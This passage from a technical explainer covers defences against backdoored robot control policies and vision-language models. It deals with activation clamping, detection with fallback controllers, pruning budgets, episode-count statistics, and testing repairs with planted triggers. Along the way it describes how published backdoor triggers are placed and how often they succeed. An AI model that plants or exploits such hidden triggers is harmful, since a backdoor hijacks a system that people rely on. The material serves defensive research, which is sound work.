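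Neurons that each stay within their limits can still have a large combined effect. If three such neurons all reach 1.2 at once, they add 1.8 in total, and the command is 0.970. That is within 0.05 of the maximum, so the attack still counts as a success. A trigger that produces an unusual combination of ordinary activations may not reach any limit.

For a neuron that outputs zero on every clean step, both limits are zero, so clamping it has the same effect as pruning it. The Decision Transformer needs separate limits for positions that hold states, actions and returns-to-go, because limits taken from all three together could be wide enough to leave almost any state activation unchanged.

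The program should also store the corrected observation in the Decision Transformer's window of recent timesteps. One version of Dai and colleagues' backdoor keeps producing the target action for up to 15 steps after a single triggered observation, because that observation stays in the window.

None of these researchers tested clamping or hidden-layer projection on a policy with continuous actions. Bharti et al. and Dai et al. corrected observations, and Yi et al. worked on text. The closest experiment is in *FlipVLA*, which restored a robot policy's activations but copied the correct values from the original, unattacked model.

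#### What clamping costs on clean steps

A simple alternative to optimising the limits is to set them at percentiles of each neuron's clean activations. With limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles, each neuron falls outside them on 2% of clean steps. Across 256 neurons, clamping therefore alters about five activations on an average clean step. If the neurons were independent, all 256 would stay within their limits on only 0.98²⁵⁶, or 0.6%, of clean steps, so clamping would alter at least one activation on the other 99.4%. Widening the limits quickly reduces this percentage.

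| Percentile limits | Activations altered per clean step | Steps with at least one altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 99 | 5.1 | 99.4% |
| 0.1 and 99.9 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.01 and 99.99 | 0.05 | 5% |

For ReLU neurons that are at zero on at least 1% of steps, the lower limit is zero and never alters an activation. If that holds for the whole layer, the figures in the first row become 2.6 altered activations per step and 92% of steps with at least one altered. Estimating the limits in the last row takes a lot of data, because only one in 10,000 clean steps falls beyond each limit.

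Many real neurons reach their extremes together, so clamping alters fewer steps than it would if they were independent, but makes larger changes on them. These are likely to be the steps when the robot is off balance, and several changes with the same sign can then add up over the following steps. The worst case is the stumble neuron from the earlier examples, which is active on 0.5% of steps. Its 99th percentile is therefore zero, and clamping silences it permanently.

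Clamping can also weaken the correction that keeps a robot upright. In the earlier tilt example, the tilt grows by 10% per step unless the policy acts, and the policy subtracts 15% of the tilt. If the clean recordings never contain a tilt above 0.01, clamping may cap the correction at 0.0015. Any tilt above 0.015 then grows until the robot falls, because the 10% growth exceeds the largest possible correction. The original policy would have recovered from such a tilt. Recordings that include large pushes and near-falls would raise the cap.

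Yi and colleagues reduce the downside of clamping by clamping activations only on suspicious inputs. They treat an activation as normal if it lies within three standard deviations of the neuron's clean mean, and flag an input if too few of its activations are normal. Across four datasets and four attacks, this detector's average AUC was 95.8%, compared with 86.1% for the best of three other detectors. They suggest setting the threshold so that it flags as many as 20% of clean inputs, since a false alarm only causes an unnecessary correction. For a robot, that would mean clamping on about 200 steps of a clean 1,000-step episode.

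### Detecting an abnormal state and switching to a fallback

A detector can stop the policy instead of correcting it. Uddin and colleagues' filter measures how much of each observation it has to remove and raises an alert if the amount exceeds the 99th percentile for clean data. Detection was almost perfect for triggers outside the safe subspace but close to chance for most triggers partly inside it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) proposes a run-time defence that works on individual steps.

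Detection does not change clean actions unless it raises a false alarm. With a 99th-percentile threshold, 1% of clean steps raise one, or about ten in a 1,000-step episode. If every alarm ended the episode, almost no clean episode would finish. To interrupt only one clean episode in 100, the defender can allow only about one false alarm per 100,000 steps, and ten recorded episodes are too few to set such a threshold reliably. False alarms do less harm with correction, because each one makes a single action slightly wrong.

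The response to an alarm depends on the machine. Vyas and colleagues suggest that a car could hand control to a human operator. A robot arm can usually stop and hold its position. A hopping robot would fall if its motors stopped, and nobody could take over in time. Each Hopper step lasts 0.008 seconds, so the 20 triggered steps that made BAFFLE's agents lose most of their return last 0.16 seconds.

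Such a robot needs a second controller that takes over automatically and only has to keep the robot upright or lower it safely. This controller must not come from the suspect policy, and the defender has to test it from the postures in which it would take over, including those that follow a few bad actions. It also needs reliable sensor readings, but the trigger may have altered the readings.

Some readings can be checked against others. For example, a joint's speed should match the change in its angle since the last step. BAFFLE's trigger overwrites three velocities, so this comparison could expose the trigger and supply replacement values for joint speeds. The comparison would not work for Half-Cheetah's forward speed, because the observation leaves out the robot's position along the track.

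*Recover Triggered States* proposes a more general replacement. A network learns to predict the next state from earlier states and actions, and the policy acts on the prediction instead of the triggered observation. The policy stays in control without a fallback, but small prediction errors grow while the trigger lasts. Suppose each prediction by the tilt model above adds an error of 0.001, and existing errors grow by 10% per step without correction. After 20 steps of relying on its own predictions, the program's predicted tilt is wrong by about 0.057.

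## Choosing how much to prune and testing the result

A defender pruning a policy has to decide when to stop without being able to measure the attack success rate (ASR). Clean return shows how much each deletion reduces the policy's skill, but not whether the backdoor is still there.

### Pruning budgets

Defenders usually set a budget, the largest loss of clean performance they will accept. Riaño and colleagues, for example, set a four-point limit for their spiking networks. They pruned about 1% of the layer at a time, and on one of their three datasets the loss reached five points, probably because the last batch pushed it past the limit. A defender can avoid this by restoring the last batch.

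*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* tests fine-pruning by deleting as many neurons as a 2.5% budget allows, then training the model for two passes through 1,000 clean samples. The attacks made two models that produce text about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, output a fixed phrase when the image contained a trigger. ASR was above 80% in every test before the defence. The table gives ASR afterwards, in per cent.

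| Attack | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.6 | 4.5 | 96.9 | 94.3 |
| Blended | 86.9 | 97.9 | 55.1 | 62.5 |
| WaNet | 52.3 | 21.7 | 1.2 | 54.9 |
| ISSBA | 17.0 | 89.5 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| TrojVLM | 3.7 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 99.8 |
| VLOOD | 0.8 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 0.0 |

Pruning left ASR above 50% in half of the 24 tests and brought it below 5% in only eight. Clean performance doesn't indicate which tests succeeded. On LLaVA captions, the models attacked with BadNets and Blended ended with almost identical caption scores, 129.1 and 128.9, although pruning had nearly removed the backdoor from one and left it mostly intact in the other. Staying within a budget limits the damage from pruning but doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

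The 2.5% limit also applied only to the pruning step. One LLaVA model's question-answering score fell 15% after the full defence, from 76.9 to 65.4. Clean training alone lowered the same score to 67.1, so the training probably caused most of the loss. Measuring clean return again after recovery training would let a defender detect a similar loss in a policy.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

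A policy's return varies between episodes, unlike an image classifier's accuracy on a fixed test set, so a tight limit on lost return is hard to apply. Suppose the return has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, and the defender runs 100 episodes of the received policy and 100 of a pruned version. The measured loss then has a standard error of about 2.8%. With a 2.5% limit, a harmless pruning level would fail about 19% of the time, and a level that actually reduces the return by 5% would pass about 19% of the time.

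Choosing the largest pruning level that passes makes the second error more likely. If four levels each reduce performance by 5% and the defender runs fresh episodes for each comparison, at least one will pass about 57% of the time.

A standard formula gives the number of episodes, n, needed for each policy:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 0.20^2}{0.05^2} \approx 250$$

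σ is the standard deviation of the return and Δ is the smallest drop worth detecting, both as fractions of the mean. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real drop of size Δ (the power) at 80%. The table gives approximate values of n for other cases.

| Standard deviation of return | 2.5% drop | 5% drop | 10% drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the mean | 250 | 63 | 16 |
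| 20% of the mean | 1,000 | 250 | 63 |
| 40% of the mean | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 |

A 2.5% budget would therefore take about 1,000 episodes per policy at the 20% noise level. A full Hopper episode lasts 8 seconds, so even 250 episodes on a real robot would take 33 minutes of hopping, plus time to reset the robot. In a simulator, the defender can start both policies from the same states and compare them in pairs. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of episodes. The saving disappears if small differences grow so fast that the shared start soon stops affecting the returns.

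*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) uses the same kind of calculation to compare training algorithms. It treats each training run as one sample, because two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies. A defender compares two finished policies, so each episode should be one sample.

Their warnings apply to both cases. In one example, they compared two groups of five training runs on Half-Cheetah and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both groups used the same algorithm. They also show that five trial runs can underestimate the standard deviation so much that the formula gives 7 runs when 17 are necessary. They recommend estimating the standard deviation from at least 20 trial runs, and then using more runs than the formula gives.

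#### Falls that the average hides

Even 20 trial episodes may be too few for a robot that rarely falls. A pruned Hopper policy might earn 3,600 in an ordinary episode but fall after earning 400 whenever it starts in one awkward posture. If 5% of episodes start that way, its average return is 3,440. This 4.4% loss is within a 5% limit, even though the policy now fails every time it starts in that posture.

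The falls also cause most of the noise. With them, the standard deviation is about 700, or 20% of the mean. But 20 trial episodes have a 36% chance of including no awkward starts. The standard deviation might then be close to the 93 that Ayabe and colleagues measured for an undamaged Hopper policy, and the formula would give five episodes.

The defender can detect this problem by testing awkward starts separately and counting falls as well as averaging returns. In the example, ten episodes from the awkward posture would reveal it. Some of the recovery states collected for scoring neurons can serve as starting points, as long as the defender keeps those states out of scoring and training.

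Returns from a robot that sometimes falls also form two clusters, but the usual statistical tests assume a bell-shaped distribution. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) measured how several tests behave when such assumptions fail. The problem is smaller with a few hundred episodes, because averages over many episodes are close to bell-shaped even when single returns aren't.

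#### A budget rule for noisy returns

A comparison that finds no significant loss doesn't prove that there is none, because the test may have had too few episodes to detect it. It is safer for the defender to calculate an upper 95% confidence limit for the loss at each pruning level and accept the level only if that limit is below the budget.

With 250 episodes per policy and a standard deviation of 20%, the standard error of the loss is 1.8%. To pass a 5% limit, the measured loss must be below about 2.1%. A pruning level that causes no loss passes about 87% of the time, and one with a true loss of 5% passes only 5% of the time.

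The defender should test the levels in increasing order and stop at the first failure. They can end up at a level that exceeds the budget only if the first such level passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many levels they planned to try. Colas and colleagues advise researchers who run many separate comparisons to correct for the number of tests, but this procedure does not need that correction.

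### Control experiments

If a defender prunes 10% of a policy's neurons and the drop in return stays within the allowed loss, they can test whether the scoring method helped by instead deleting the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. If random deletion lowers return no more than scored pruning does, the policy had spare neurons and the scores did nothing to protect its skill. In a policy with a known trigger, the same comparison can show whether the scores find backdoor neurons better than chance.

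One random draw isn't enough for a control, because a single draw can easily make random removal look effective. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* proposes a defence that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and removes the directions of change that seem to serve the backdoor. The control removed the same number of random directions, with five draws for each of six attacks. Average ASR was between 37% and 71% depending on the attack, but single draws ranged from 0% to 100%.

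Another control removed the directions most similar to those of normal training. This stopped two of the six attacks completely, but caption scores for those two fell by about 9%. Damaging a model's general performance can therefore stop a backdoor, so a low ASR is weak evidence of a successful repair if clean performance has also dropped.

Running the whole procedure on a policy known to be clean shows how the repair affects performance when there is no backdoor to remove. When the paper's defence was applied to four models without a backdoor, it found directions to remove in all of them. Clean scores rose in three cases and fell from 71.0 to 66.9 in the fourth. Because the method finds directions to remove even in clean models, it can't be used to decide whether a policy has a backdoor. All three of these controls tested weight directions, and no published study seems to have run them for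 neurons in a control policy.

The clean policy can also be used to check the trigger itself. Riaño and colleagues applied their triggers to an unpoisoned network, which predicted the attacker's class at most 1.2% of the time, compared with 100% for the strongest trigger after poisoning. This check matters even more for a policy than for a classifier, because a clean policy may sometimes take the target action in ordinary running, and odd sensor readings can disturb it.

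A defender who can train a clean policy as good as the suspect one should use the clean policy. The control is worth running when the available clean policy is weaker, comes from an earlier version, or was trained on a related task with the same network design.

### Planting a known trigger

The defender can't measure ASR for the unknown trigger, but they can train a separate test policy on the same task, poison it with a trigger of their own and apply the same pruning procedure. They should choose the test policy's pruning level from its clean return alone, as they will for the suspect policy, and measure ASR only at the end. Otherwise they will pick the level that happens to work on the known trigger.

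Training a test policy takes data that the defender may not have. The defender can instead plant the trigger in a copy of the suspect policy, since the attack by Dai and colleagues needs only a trained Decision Transformer and about 0.3% of the trajectories in a dataset. The copy has the same dormant neurons and spare capacity as the original. But a backdoor added to a finished policy may use different neurons from one learned during training. The copy may also contain the original backdoor, which could affect where the new one forms.

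Before pruning, the defender has to confirm that the planted trigger works, because a low ASR after pruning is evidence of success only if the ASR was high beforehand. Many triggers don't work. In Dai and colleagues' preliminary tests on Half-Cheetah, a trigger in the first three readings had an ASR of 0.915, but one in readings 1, 10 and 14 had an ASR of zero. The target action also mattered. On Walker2D, ASR was 0.993 when the target was the maximum on every motor and 0.110 when it was zero on every motor.

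If the procedure fails to remove a trigger the defender planted, that is strong evidence against it, because the defender controlled the conditions. Success is weaker evidence because it only shows that the procedure can remove that kind of backdoor from that kind of network, and an unknown trigger may use other neurons. On LLaVA captions, for example, fine-pruning reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.6% but left that of Blended at 86.9%. Success may not carry over to a different network either, since fine-pruning left the ASR of BadNets at 96.9% on Qwen.

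Testing with several different planted backdoors therefore gives better evidence than testing with one. A reasonable set for a robot would include a backdoor with an extreme target action, one with a target in the middle of the range, and a BAFFLE-style backdoor with no fixed target. Some should be planted by poisoning the training data and others by changing a finished policy. Even a full set covers only attacks that the defender thought of.

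#### What zero successes means

If the planted trigger never works in n trials, its true success rate could still be above zero. A trigger that works with probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so the defender can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. With no successes in 100 trials the limit is 3%, and with none in 300 it is 1%. A single success raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

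The trials must be independent. Twenty consecutive triggered steps from one episode involve nearly the same state, so they provide much less evidence than twenty independent trials. Triggering one step in each of n episodes, as Dai and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

A small success rate per step can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep the trigger on. If the trigger has a 3% chance of success at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one success in 20 steps is 46%. The defender should therefore also hold the trigger on for several steps and measure the return. All of these figures apply only to triggers that the defender planted.

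### A procedure, and when to retrain

Some of the steps below are published methods, and others are proposals that nobody appears to have tested on a backdoored control policy. The note after each step identifies which kind it is.

1. Check whether there are enough trusted data to train a new policy. If there are, compare the cost of doing so with the cost of the remaining steps. (Proposal.)
2. Run at least 20 trial episodes of the received policy, calculate the sample size and measure its return. Test awkward starts separately. (Colas and colleagues published the trial runs and the calculation for training algorithms. The separate starts are a proposal.)
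3. Plant several triggers in test policies and confirm that each one works. (The attacks are published, and researchers test defences on triggers they planted themselves. Using the result to judge a policy with an unknown trigger is a proposal.)
4. Prune the suspect policy and the test policies in small steps, using the same scores and the same budget for each. Stop at the first level that fails the confidence limit. (Budgets are published for classifiers and image-language models. The confidence limit and the stopping order are proposals for policies.)
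5. Give each pruned policy the same recovery training, then measure clean return, falls from awkward starts and the planted ASR again. (Tests on classifiers show that this training can revive a backdoor.)
6. Repeat the pruning with at least five random choices of neurons, and once on a clean policy. (Published for weight directions in image-language models, and a proposal for neurons in policies.)
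7. If the policy passes, train it only on trusted data from then on. (In the image-language tests, as few as 50 poisoned samples brought back a high ASR in models that had been through fine-pruning or channel Lipschitz pruning.)

The defender should stop and retrain if any planted trigger still works after step 5, if no pruning level both blocks the triggers and stays within the budget, or if the pruned policy falls more often from awkward starts. Dai and colleagues' pruned Decision Transformers would have failed here with a 5% budget. It is reasonable to try one more scoring method after a failure, but if the defender tries many, one may pass by luck, so a method that passes after earlier failures should be tested again on newly planted triggers.

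Retraining a small policy often takes less compute than one might expect. Testing the received policy and ten pruning levels over 250 episodes of 1,000 steps each takes 2.75 million simulator steps, not counting controls, which is more than a typical D4RL dataset contains. The MiniGrid agents, however, needed 60 million frames of training, so testing them would take far fewer steps than retraining them.

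Computing time also gives little reason to avoid retraining a small Decision Transformer. Dai and colleagues suppressed the trigger by fine-tuning for a tenth as many steps as the original training, which left benign task performance at 0.917. Full retraining would take only ten times as long. The difference between fine-tuning and retraining is much larger for a vision-language model with billions of weights, where fine-pruning took about half an hour on two graphics processors.

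A lack of trusted data is usually the obstacle to training a replacement policy. Ten clean episodes are enough to score neurons and fine-tune a policy, but rarely enough to train a good one from scratch. With a trusted controller, recording a million Hopper steps takes about 2.2 hours of running time. Repair is worth attempting first if collecting data means crashing an expensive robot or hiring expert operators for months. A policy that could injure someone needs a stricter standard, because tests with planted triggers, however many, cannot rule out that the attacker's own trigger still works.
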